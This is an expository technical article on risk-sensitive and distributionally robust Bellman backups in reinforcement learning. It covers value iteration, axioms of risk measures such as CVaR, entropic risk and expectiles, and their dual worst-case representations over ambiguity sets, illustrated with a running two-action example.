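# Risk-sensitive and distributionally robust Bellman backups in reinforcement learning

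## The Bellman backup and the place where risk enters it

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) learns from the rewards that follow. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on an update called the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. The backup sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus a summary of the values of the situations that could come next, ordinarily their average. Risk-sensitive and distributionally robust methods keep the rest of the update but replace the average with a more cautious summary. Risk-sensitive methods use a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, and distributionally robust methods use the lowest average over several models of the world.

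### Markov decision processes and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a vehicle or the health of a patient. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s,a), and the next state s' is drawn from the probability distribution P(·|s,a). The process is called Markov because the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. P is the nominal model, which generates the data and serves as the reference when other models are considered.

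A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Following it produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Since 0 ≤ γ < 1, the sum is finite if the rewards are bounded. If every reward is 1, the return is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, a rough count of how many steps ahead still matter. Some problems instead stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and need no discounting.

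The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy maximizes the expected return from every state. The goal is to find the value function V⋆ and Q-function Q⋆ of such a policy.

### The ordinary backup

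The backup ties the two functions together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], with s' drawn from P(·|s,a)

To evaluate a fixed policy, the backup sets V(s') to the average of Q(s',a') over the actions the policy might choose. To search for the best policy, it sets V(s') to the largest Q(s',a').

The running example is a decision problem with two actions, neither of which gives an immediate reward. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The safe action leads to a state worth 8. The expected next-state value is 9 for the risky action and 8 for the safe one. The ordinary backup multiplies both by the same discount factor, so it picks the risky action.

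The expectation is the sum of P(s'|s,a)V(s') over all next states, which is linear in P and in V separately. Raising the value of the good state by 1 raises the risky action's expectation by 0.9, whatever the values were before. Moving 0.1 of probability from the good state to the bad one lowers it by 1, whether the chance of failure goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.5 to 0.6. In matrix form the backup is Q = r + γPV, which is, strictly speaking, affine because of the constant r. Taking the best action is not linear, but it is a separate step from the averaging and doesn't require knowing P.

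### Value iteration and why it converges

The backup defines Q through V, and V in turn depends on Q, so applying it once is not enough to find either. Value iteration starts from an arbitrary guess and applies the backup to every state repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example in which a machine is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and wears it out with probability one half, keeping a worn one earns 0.2, and replacing either costs 0.5 and yields a good machine. With γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of zero, the first backup gives values of 1 for good and 0.2 for worn. The second gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.54 for good and −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 for worn, where replacing is now better than keeping. The true values are about 5.34 and 4.31. The choice of actions is already correct after two backups, but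 the largest error in the values is still 3.12 after four.

This process is slow, but it always converges, because each backup brings any two value functions closer together. For a given action, the reward cancels when we subtract one backed-up value from the other, which leaves γ times the average difference between the two functions at the next state. That average cannot exceed the largest difference at any state. Choosing the best action does not widen the gap either. For example, if two actions are worth 3 and 5 under one function and 4.5 and 4 under the other, the values differ by as much as 1.5 for a single action, but the best available values differ by only 0.5.

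The largest difference over all states is the sup norm, written ‖·‖∞, and an update that shrinks the distance between any two inputs by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 does the rest. A contraction on a space without gaps, which includes every finite list of numbers, leaves exactly one point unchanged, and repeating it from any start leads to that point. For value iteration,

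‖V_k − V⋆‖∞ ≤ γ^k ‖V₀ − V⋆‖∞

where V_k is the guess after k backups. The number of backups needed grows roughly with the effective horizon. In the machine example, Rawat counts 6 to bring the error below 0.01 at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99. With a fixed horizon H the theorem is unnecessary: the value after the last step is zero, and H backups, working backwards from there, give the exact answer.

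### Replacing the expectation

The layout of the backup does not require an average. Any rule that turns the possible next-state values and their probabilities into one number will fit in the same place:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γρ(V), with s' drawn from P(·|s,a)

Here ρ is the environment risk operator, and the expectation is one choice of ρ among many. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduced such operators as "Markov risk measures" and derived dynamic programming equations and a value iteration method for both finite-horizon and discounted problems. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) reached the same form by writing the expected return as nested expectations and replacing each expectation with a risk operator.

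In the running example, a sensible ρ assigns the risky action a value between its worst outcome, 0, and its best, 10. The safe action has only one outcome, so its value stays at 8. The preferred action therefore changes to the safe one when ρ lowers the risky action's value by more than 1 from its expectation of 9. This takes only a little caution, and how much each operator applies depends on its formula and parameters.

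### What ρ covers and what it leaves out

A single step involves several kinds of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. In the formula above, ρ covers only the next state.

In the simplest case, the reward itself is random. The standard theory can replace a random reward with its mean without changing any value. Under ρ, this replacement discards risk the agent may care about, so Shen and colleagues put the reward inside the operator along with the next state. Here r(s,a) is a known number, so it can stay outside.

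When a policy chooses actions at random, the modeller has to decide whether to apply ρ to that randomness. Shen and colleagues apply the operator only to each action separately, then take an ordinary average over the policy's choices. Mixing actions then never beats the best single action, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) shows that in other formulations with risk measures, a randomised policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one, whereas in the ordinary theory some deterministic policy is always optimal.

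For games, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses an "environment risk operator" and a second operator for opponents' actions. The two are separate because the environment's randomness stays the same over time, while opponents change their strategies as they learn. A single operator for both would measure risk against a changing distribution.

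The last source of uncertainty is error in the model itself. The 0.1 chance of failure was estimated from data or built into a simulator, and it may be wrong. In the standard terms, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) uses, aleatoric uncertainty is the inherent randomness of events and remains even with a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the model, and more data reduces it.

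Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an inner operator for uncertainty about the next state and an outer one for uncertainty about the model. They give the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the true income distribution. She could blend the candidate distributions into one and look at its bottom 5%. Or she could compute the bottom-5% average under each candidate, then average over the worst half of the candidates. The second calculation protects the poor even if her picture of the economy is wrong, which the first does not guarantee.

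### Two reasons to change the backup

One reason to give up an average that works is dislike of bad luck. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that optimising an expected total makes sense when the goal is good performance over many runs. An agent that faces the running example a hundred times and always takes the risky action collects about 900, and its chance of ending up with less than the safe action's 800 is below one in a thousand. An agent that faces it once has a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing with the risky action. Rigter gives the example of a treatment plan that works best for most patients but badly harms a few. A patient goes through treatment once, and may reasonably prefer a milder plan with a slightly worse typical result.

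The other reason is distrust of the model. If the risky action fails with probability p, it is worth 10(1−p) on average, so it beats the safe action only when p is below 0.2. If the true failure rate at deployment might be 0.25, the risky action might be worth only 7.5, and even a risk-neutral agent has reason to choose the safe one. A distributionally robust backup uses the lowest expected value over an ambiguity set, which is the set of transition models considered plausible. Chen and colleagues motivate this approach with policies that do well in a simulator but fail after small changes in the system's dynamics.

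The two attitudes are easy to tell apart in principle. Rigter notes that a robust agent of this kind guards against a wrong model but is risk-neutral about the randomness within each model, which suits a policy that will run many times. It also doesn't need to know which models are more likely. However, it may give up performance in almost all cases to protect against a remote possibility. A risk-sensitive agent weighs outcomes by their probability and may accept a small chance of a bad one.

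For a wide class of ρ, however, the risk-averse value of an action equals its worst-case value over a suitable set of transition models. The section "Risk aversion as a worst case over transition models" derives this duality result.

### What rests on linearity

Value iteration needs the backup to be a contraction, and many backups remain contractions when a nonlinear operator replaces the average. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) proves that the backup is a contraction when it uses the entropic risk measure, and the proof starts as in the ordinary case, by cancelling the reward. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) relies on the same property for the robust backup, provided the worst model can be chosen separately for each state and action.

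Expectations nest, meaning that an average of conditional averages is the overall average, so repeated one-step backups compute the expected return of the whole run. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) traces the recursive solution theory of ordinary MDPs to this fact. Most other operators lack this property, so applying one at every step can give a different answer from applying it once to the total return.

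Linearity also makes a fixed policy easy to evaluate. For the policy that keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, Rawat's example reduces to two equations:

V(good) = 1 + 0.45 V(good) + 0.45 V(worn)

V(worn) = −0.5 + 0.9 V(good)

Solving them gives 5.34 and 4.31 without iteration. In general the solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix and P and r are now the transition matrix and reward vector under the chosen policy. With a nonlinear ρ there is usually no such matrix to invert.

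The largest loss is statistical. A learner rarely knows P and works from sampled next states. For a fixed V, using an estimated model P̂ in the ordinary backup gives an error of γ(P̂ − P)V. This is γ times the error of a sample average, so classical inequalities bound it. Hoeffding's inequality implies that 185 samples of the risky action are enough to estimate its expectation to within 1, the margin between the two actions, with 95% probability. Many standard algorithms update from a single sampled next state, which works because one sample is noisy but correct on average. In the robust backup, as Chen and colleagues explain, the error in P̂ passes through the search for the worst model, so its effect is generally nonlinear, often has no closed formula, and depends heavily on the shape of the ambiguity set.

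## The risk measures used inside backups

Many risk measures can take the place of ρ, and researchers classify them by a short list of axioms. The axioms come from finance and are newer than risk-sensitive dynamic programming. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the "certain equivalent" of the rewards from a Markov decision process, which is the sure amount that an agent with an exponential utility function values as much as the random rewards. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, later proposed four desirable properties for a measure of financial risk and called measures with all four coherent. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, extended the theory to the larger class of convex measures. Ruszczyński (2010) then combined the axiomatic theory with dynamic programming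 in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*.

### The axioms

Let X be the value of the next state, V(s'), treated as a random number, so that ρ(X) means the same as ρ(V).

Monotonicity means that raising the values of next states never lowers an action's score. If V is at least as high as W in every state, then ρ(V) ≥ ρ(W). In the running example, raising the bad state's value from 0 to 2 must not lower the risky action's score.

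Translation invariance means that adding a constant c to every next-state value adds exactly c to ρ, so a known reward can be placed inside or outside the operator with the same result. Most authors also set ρ(0) = 0. Together, these conditions make the value of any sure outcome equal to the outcome itself, so every measure below gives the safe action a value of 8. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, researchers agree that any risk measure needs at least monotonicity and translation invariance.

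Concavity means that spreading a stake never lowers the score. For any λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λV + (1−λ)W) ≥ λρ(V) + (1−λ)ρ(W)

Suppose an agent could put half a stake in each of two independent copies of the risky action. It would get 10 with probability 0.81, 5 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01. The mean is still 9, but the chance of getting nothing falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A concave ρ that depends only on probabilities and values never gives the split stake a lower value than a full stake in one copy. For rewards, concavity is the mathematical form of risk aversion. Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, leave concavity out of their definition of a risk measure because real people are cautious in some situations and seek risk in others.

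A risk measure ρ is positively homogeneous if ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0. Doubling all values then doubles the score, so the ranking of actions doesn't depend on the unit of reward.

A risk measure ρ is law invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the values, not on which state has which value. A worst-case expectation over a set of models may not be law invariant. Suppose states A and B each have nominal probability 0.5, and the ambiguity set lets the probability of A rise to 0.7 but not fall. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the lowest expectation is 5. If the values are swapped, the lowest expectation is 3, although the nominal distribution of values is the same.

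### Convex, coherent, and the problem of signs

A convex risk measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and concavity. A coherent one is also positively homogeneous. Many papers define coherence with superadditivity, ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), in place of concavity. Föllmer and Weber (2015) note in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that any two of concavity, positive homogeneity and superadditivity imply the third, so the two definitions are equivalent. They consider coherence less compelling than convexity in finance, since it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any size.

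A concave function can be called a "convex" risk measure because the term comes from finance, where a risk measure is the capital that a firm must add to a position to make it acceptable. Better outcomes lower this measure, a sure gain of c lowers it by c, and it is convex because diversification should not increase risk. A score of 5 in the reward convention becomes −5 in the finance convention, which means that the holder could withdraw 5 and still have an acceptable position. Control papers that minimise costs apply the measure to losses, so it rises with its input and a sure loss of c adds c, but risk aversion still corresponds to convexity. Flipping the sign of both the input and the output converts a cost measure into a reward measure.

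Papers also define these parameters differently. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, the level of CVaR is the share of outcomes outside the bad tail, so the running example's 0.2 would be written as 0.8. *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) uses rewards and states the axioms as above, but its entropic parameter is negative for a risk-averse agent.

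### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. If q(y) is the quantile function, which gives the value that X stays at or below with probability y, then

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(y) dy

At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the risky action's outcomes consists of the 0.1 chance of 0 and another 0.1 taken from the chance of 10. Their average is 5, well below the safe action's score. The risky action scores 10 − 1/α for α above 0.1 and 0 below that, so it beats the safe action only if α is above 0.5. This measure is also called average value at risk or expected shortfall.

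Some papers, including *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023), give a simpler formula for CVaR, the expectation of X given that X is at or below its α-quantile. This formula is correct for continuous distributions but can be badly wrong when there are finitely many next states. In the running example, the 0.2-quantile is 10 and every outcome is at or below 10, so the formula gives the plain mean of 9 instead of the correct CVaR of 5.

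The optimisation form avoids this trap and needs no sorting of outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − X, 0)] }

Here η is a trial threshold, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. In the running example with α = 0.2, X falls below a threshold between 0 and 10 only when the action fails, so the expression is η − 5 × 0.1η = 0.5η. Above 10, it is 45 − 4η. The maximum is therefore 5, at η = 10. The best threshold is always an α-quantile of X. The formula is practical for a learner because it contains an ordinary expectation for each fixed η.

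### Entropic risk

The measure behind Howard and Matheson's work is

ρ_β(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)]

The exponential gives low values more weight, and the logarithm converts the result back to units of reward. As β approaches 0 the measure approaches the expectation, and as β grows it approaches the worst outcome. For the risky action, the expectation inside the logarithm is 0.9 exp(−10β) + 0.1. This gives a score of 8.41 at β = 0.1 and 7.53 at β = 0.2, and the preferred action changes from risky to safe at β of about 0.15.

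*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses a Taylor expansion to show that, for small β, the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The variance of the risky action is 9, so the approximation gives 8.55 at β = 0.1 and 8.10 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.2 the approximation still ranks the risky action higher, but the exact formula doesn't. The approximation drops the higher moments, which matter for a gamble with a rare, large loss.

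Entropic risk satisfies every axiom except positive homogeneity, so changing the unit of reward can change the agent's choice. If all values in the running example double, the safe action is worth 16 and the risky one scores 15.06 at β = 0.1, so the agent switches from the risky action to the safe one. Anyone who rescales rewards has to divide β by the same factor to keep the same behaviour. The discount factor causes a similar problem, because γρ_β(V) equals the entropic risk of γV at parameter β/γ. Some papers discount inside the operator and others outside it, so the same β defines slightly different problems.

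Unlike most other utility functions used in economics, exponential utility gives a translation-invariant certainty equivalent. For an increasing utility function u, the certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). With the square root as u, the risky action is worth 8.1, and adding 10 to both outcomes raises its value by about 10.75 instead of the 10 that translation invariance requires. Föllmer and Weber attribute to Bruno de Finetti (1931) the result that the only monotone and translation-invariant certainty equivalents are the plain mean and the exponential family.

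### Optimized certainty equivalents

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle found a way to use other utility functions without losing translation invariance. Their optimized certainty equivalent, or OCE, is

OCE_u(X) = sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

where u is concave and non-decreasing, u(0) = 0, and the slope of u at 0 is 1 (or the slopes on the two sides of a kink at 0 bracket 1). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a person who expects an uncertain income X, consumes η today and keeps the uncertain remainder X − η, which u then discounts for risk. The OCE is the value of the best split. Adding c to the income simply raises the best η by c, which gives translation invariance.

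The choice of u decides which measure comes out:

- u(t) = t gives the expectation.
- u(t) = −(1/α) max(−t, 0) gives the optimisation form of CVaR.
- u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β gives entropic risk.

In the exponential case, setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives exp(βη) E[exp(−βX)] = 1, so the best η is the entropic risk of X. At this η, E[u(X − η)] is zero, so the OCE equals η.

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) adds a less familiar case, a weighted average of the expectation and CVaR. The function u is then two straight lines that meet at 0, with a steeper slope for shortfalls. With equal weights and α = 0.2, the slopes are 0.5 above zero and 3 below it, and the risky action scores 7, halfway between its mean of 9 and its CVaR of 5. The paper describes this mixture as perhaps more relevant in practice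 than pure CVaR, which depends only on outcomes in the tail.

An OCE never exceeds the expectation (*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, 2026), so it always represents risk aversion or risk neutrality. For costs, the same construction takes an infimum over η and replaces u with a convex function. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) starts from the cost version and reflects it to handle rewards.

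### Spectral and distortion measures

CVaR weights all outcomes in the bad tail equally and ignores the rest. A spectral measure replaces this cut-off with any weighting that favours bad outcomes:

ρ_φ(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(y) q(y) dy

The weight φ is never negative, never increases with y, and integrates to 1. Setting φ to 1/α for y up to α and to 0 above it gives CVaR. Every spectral measure is coherent and is an average of CVaRs at different levels.

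Distortion measures apply the adjustment to probabilities. For values that are never negative,

ρ_g(X) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(X > x)) dx

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, this is the expectation. The risky action exceeds every x below 10 with probability 0.9, so its score is 10 × g(0.9). With g(p) = pⁿ, the measure has a simple interpretation, which Föllmer and Weber give in the finance convention: it is the expected value of the worst of n independent draws. The risky action scores 8.1 with two draws and 7.29 with three, so an agent that judges it by the worst of three picks the safe action.

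Liang and Luo state that a distortion measure of rewards is coherent exactly when its distortion function g is convex. In papers about losses, g must be concave instead. The spectral measures are the coherent distortion measures with continuous g. Entropic risk is not a distortion measure, because distortion measures are positively homogeneous and entropic risk is not.

Value at risk is the best-known distortion measure that is not coherent. In the reward convention it is the α-quantile of X, and its g is a step function. At α = 0.15 it scores the risky action at 10, as if failure were impossible. It scores the half-and-half blend of two independent copies at 5, because the chance of at least one failure is 0.19, which is above α. The quantile therefore penalises diversification here. CVaR at the same level correctly favours the blend, scoring it at 4.67 and a single copy at 3.33.

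### Utility-based shortfall and expectiles

Utility-based shortfall uses the same kind of function u as the OCE but combines it with X differently. In the reward convention, with the threshold of acceptability at zero, it is

ρ(X) = the largest m for which E[u(X − m)] ≥ 0

Shortfall is the largest amount m that can be subtracted from a gamble's payoff while keeping its expected utility at zero or above. Computing it requires solving an equation for m, whereas an optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) requires a maximisation. With exponential utility, both give entropic risk.

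If u is a pair of straight lines that meet at 0, with a slope for shortfalls k times as steep as the slope for gains (k ≥ 1), the result is an expectile. It is the number m that balances the two sides:

E[max(X − m, 0)] = k E[max(m − X, 0)]

For the risky action, the equation is 0.9(10 − m) = 0.1km, so m = 9/(0.9 + 0.1k). This gives m = 9 at k = 1, 8.18 at k = 2 and 7.5 at k = 3.

Expectiles are coherent and, unlike CVaR on its own, elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if it minimises an expected error of some kind. An expectile minimises the average squared error when overestimates are weighted k times as heavily as underestimates, so ordinary regression with unequal weights can estimate it. Föllmer and Weber report that, under mild conditions, expectiles are the only measures that are coherent, law-invariant and elicitable.

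### Mean minus variance

The most familiar risk penalty comes from Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory. It subtracts a multiple c of the variance from the mean, giving E[X] − c Var(X). A common variant subtracts a multiple κ of the standard deviation instead. The risky action has variance 9 and standard deviation 3, so it scores 9 − 9c or 9 − 3κ.

Both formulas fail monotonicity. For example, suppose c = 1 and one action leads to a state worth 0 for sure, so it scores 0. Another action leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so it scores 5 − 25 = −20. The second action is never worse than the first and is better half the time, yet the backup would give it the lower value.

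The reason is that variance counts outcomes above the mean as risk. If an outcome x has probability p, raising it slightly raises the mean at rate p and the variance at rate 2p(x − E[X]), so the score falls when x is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. With c = 1, any small improvement to an outcome more than 0.5 above the mean lowers the action's score. Using the standard deviation instead doesn't solve the problem. If an action gives 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its score is negative whenever p/(1 − p) is below κ², so a small enough p produces a violation for any κ above zero.

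The violation cannot occur if values are bounded and c is small enough. If all next-state values lie between 0 and 10, any c ≤ 0.05 is safe, but even c = 0.05 lowers the risky action's score only to 8.55, which is not enough to change the choice.

Every OCE is monotone and mean-variance is not, but mean-variance appears in lists of OCEs, including those in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* and *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026). These lists use the utility t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c) and a constant after that, so the utility never declines. Its OCE equals the mean minus c times the variance only when no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c), a condition that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state for c = 1/2. The condition fails in the counterexample, where the second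 action has an OCE of 0.25 but a mean-variance value of −20. An algorithm built on this utility therefore has a monotone objective, but with large penalties it no longer optimises the mean-variance formula.

The table below gives the axioms for each measure in the reward convention. Its last column shows when the safe action is better under each measure in the running example.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Concave | Positively homogeneous | Law-invariant | Safe action wins when |
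|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | never |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | α < 0.5 |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | β above about 0.15 |
| OCE | yes | yes | yes | if u is two straight lines meeting at 0 | yes | depends on u |
| Spectral | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | the worst tenth has weight above 0.2 |
| Distortion | yes | yes | if g is convex | yes | yes | g(0.9) < 0.8 |
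| Value at risk | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | α ≤ 0.1 |
| Utility-based shortfall | yes | yes | yes | if u is two straight lines meeting at 0 | yes | depends on u |
| Expectile | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | k > 2.25 |
| Mean − κ × standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | κ > 1/3 |
| Mean − c × variance | no | yes | yes | no | yes | c > 1/9 |

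## Risk aversion as a worst case over transition models

CVaR at level 0.2 gives the risky action in the running example a value of 5. A risk-neutral agent who believed that the action fails half the time would assign it the same value. The two values match because every concave, monotone and translation-invariant ρ equals an ordinary expectation under a pessimistic transition model, plus a penalty for how far that model differs from P. A cautious backup can therefore represent either aversion to bad outcomes under P or distrust of P itself.

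### The dual representation

Let q be any probability distribution over next states. The representation is

ρ(V) = min over q of { E_q[V] + D(q) }

where D(q) is a penalty that does not depend on V and may be infinite. We can picture an adversary who picks q to make the agent's prospects as poor as possible, while the penalty discourages implausible choices. The penalty comes from ρ itself:

D(q) = sup over V of { ρ(V) − E_q[V] }

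This is the largest amount by which ρ can exceed the expectation under q. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states the theorem for finitely many outcomes and for rewards, and the proof in that case is short.

Half of it follows from the definition. Since D(q) ≥ ρ(V) − E_q[V] for every V, the sum E_q[V] + D(q) is never below ρ(V), whatever q is. We still need a q that reaches equality. At any V, a concave function on a finite list of numbers has a tangent plane that lies nowhere below its graph. So there are weights g, one for each next state, with

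ρ(W) ≤ ρ(V) + Σ g(s')(W(s') − V(s')) for every W

If W is V plus a constant c, the inequality becomes c ≤ c Σ g(s') by translation invariance. This must hold for positive and negative c, so the weights g(s') sum to 1. If W is V with one state's value raised by 1, monotonicity gives ρ(W) ≥ ρ(V), so that state's weight is not negative. The weights therefore form a probability distribution q. By the inequality, ρ(W) − E_q[W] never exceeds ρ(V) − E_q[V], so D(q) = ρ(V) − E_q[V], which is the equality we wanted. With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also needs a continuity condition, which *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* calls the Fatou property.

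The proof breaks down without monotonicity. For example, the mean minus the variance is concave and translation-invariant but not monotone. For a gamble between 0 and 10 with equal probability, the tangent weights are 5.5 on the bad outcome and −4.5 on the good one. They sum to 1, but they can't be transition probabilities because one is negative.

For a coherent ρ the penalty takes only two values. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying V by λ multiplies ρ(V) − E_q[V] by λ, so if the difference is positive for any V, it grows without limit. D(q) is therefore either 0 or infinite, and the formula becomes a plain worst case:

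ρ(V) = min over q in U of E_q[V]

Here U is the set of distributions with zero penalty. Conversely, for any penalty whose smallest value is 0, the minimum defines a concave, monotone and translation-invariant ρ with ρ(0) = 0. The minimum over any non-empty closed set of distributions defines a coherent ρ.

A risk measure of the nominal distribution also does not depend on the value of any state that has zero probability under P. If q gave such a state positive probability, lowering the state's value would reduce E_q[V] without limit while leaving ρ(V) unchanged, so the penalty for q must be infinite.

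### Two adversaries on the running example

For CVaR at level α, the set U contains every distribution q with q(s') ≤ P(s')/α for all s'. To see why, we give the constraint that q sums to 1 a multiplier η. The adversary can then choose each q(s') separately, setting it to P(s')/α where V(s') < η and to 0 where V(s') > η. The resulting minimum is η − (1/α) E[max(η − V, 0)], and maximising over η gives the optimisation form of CVaR from the previous section.

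At α = 0.2, the adversary may multiply any probability by at most 5. It raises the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.5, leaving 0.5 for the good state, and the value is 5.

The penalty for entropic risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by β, where KL(q‖P) = Σ q(s') log(q(s')/P(s')). This measures how much q differs from P and is zero only when they are equal. The adversary's best choice reweights P exponentially:

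q_β(s') = P(s') exp(−βV(s')) / E[exp(−βV)]

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives an identity for every q:

E_q[V] + (1/β) KL(q‖P) = ρ_β(V) + (1/β) KL(q‖q_β)

The last term is never negative and is zero at q_β, so the minimum of the left side is ρ_β(V). At β = 0.2, the risky action's two weights are 0.1 for the bad state and 0.9 exp(−2) ≈ 0.122 for the good one. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the bad state probability 0.45. The expectation is then 5.49 and the penalty is 2.04, which add up to 7.53, as in the previous section. So a fairly moderate entropic score corresponds to an adversary nearly as harsh as the CVaR one, but the penalty adds back part of the loss.

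### From a set of models to a backup

A designer can also start from the ambiguity set. The robust backup is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over q in U(s,a) of E_q[V]

and U(s,a) is usually a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of P(·|s,a). Solved directly, the minimisation has one unknown for every possible next state, and value iteration repeats it for every state and action. For the common balls, duality replaces it with a search over a single number.

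**Total variation.** The total-variation distance is half the sum of |q(s') − P(s')|, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into q. With radius ε, the adversary takes ε of probability from the best states and moves it to the worst one. The dual is

max over η of { E_P[min(V, η)] − ε(η − min V) }

Capping V at a threshold η cannot raise its expectation, and moving ε of probability can lower the expectation of the capped function by at most ε times its range, so each η gives a lower bound on the worst-case expectation. The bound is exact when the ε of probability on the highest values of V lies at or above η and the rest lies at or below it. With ε = 0.1, the bound for the risky action is 0.8η for thresholds up to 10, so its worst-case value is 8.0, equal to the safe action's nominal value.

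The tie holds only if the adversary must stay within the states that P can reach, and many total-variation balls don't impose this limit. If the adversary can also send the safe action to the worthless state, the safe action's value falls to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 at the same radius, and the risky action has the higher value until ε reaches 0.5. A robust backup therefore does not always favour an action whose outcome is certain under P, because the designer may distrust that certainty too.

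When P can reach the worst state, the total-variation value equals (1−ε) times CVaR at level 1−ε, plus ε times the worst value. In the example, this is 0.9 × 8.89 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.

**Kullback–Leibler.** If KL(q‖P) is at most δ, the identity for entropic risk gives E_q[V] ≥ ρ_β(V) − δ/β for every β. The best of these bounds is exact:

min over the ball of E_q[V] = max over β > 0 of { ρ_β(V) − δ/β }

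Grand-Clément calls the result entropic value at risk at level α, where δ = −log α. At α = 0.2, it gives the risky action a score of about 1.35, compared with 5 under CVaR at the same level. The CVaR adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1/α, so the divergence is at most log(1/α) = δ. The ball of radius δ therefore contains every model in the CVaR set, as well as others.

**Chi-square.** This distance is Σ (q(s') − P(s'))²/P(s'), with radius δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expectation can fall by at most √δ standard deviations. If the adversary could use negative probabilities, the worst case would be exactly the mean minus √δ standard deviations. Since it cannot, the dual caps the values first:

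max over η of { E_P[min(V, η)] − √(δ Var_P(min(V, η))) }

The cap fixes the failure of monotonicity described in the previous section. If every next-state value is nonnegative, so is the score, because η = 0 is always available. For the risky action, the cap has no effect until δ reaches 9, so the value up to that point is 9 − 3√δ.

**Wasserstein.** The distances above count how much probability moves but not how far. The Wasserstein distance needs a distance d between states and measures the cheapest way to carry P to q, where the cost is probability times distance. If each unit of cost has price λ, every bit of probability at s' moves to the state y with the lowest V(y) + λd(s',y). The dual is

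max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P[min over y of (V(y) + λd(s',y))] − λε }

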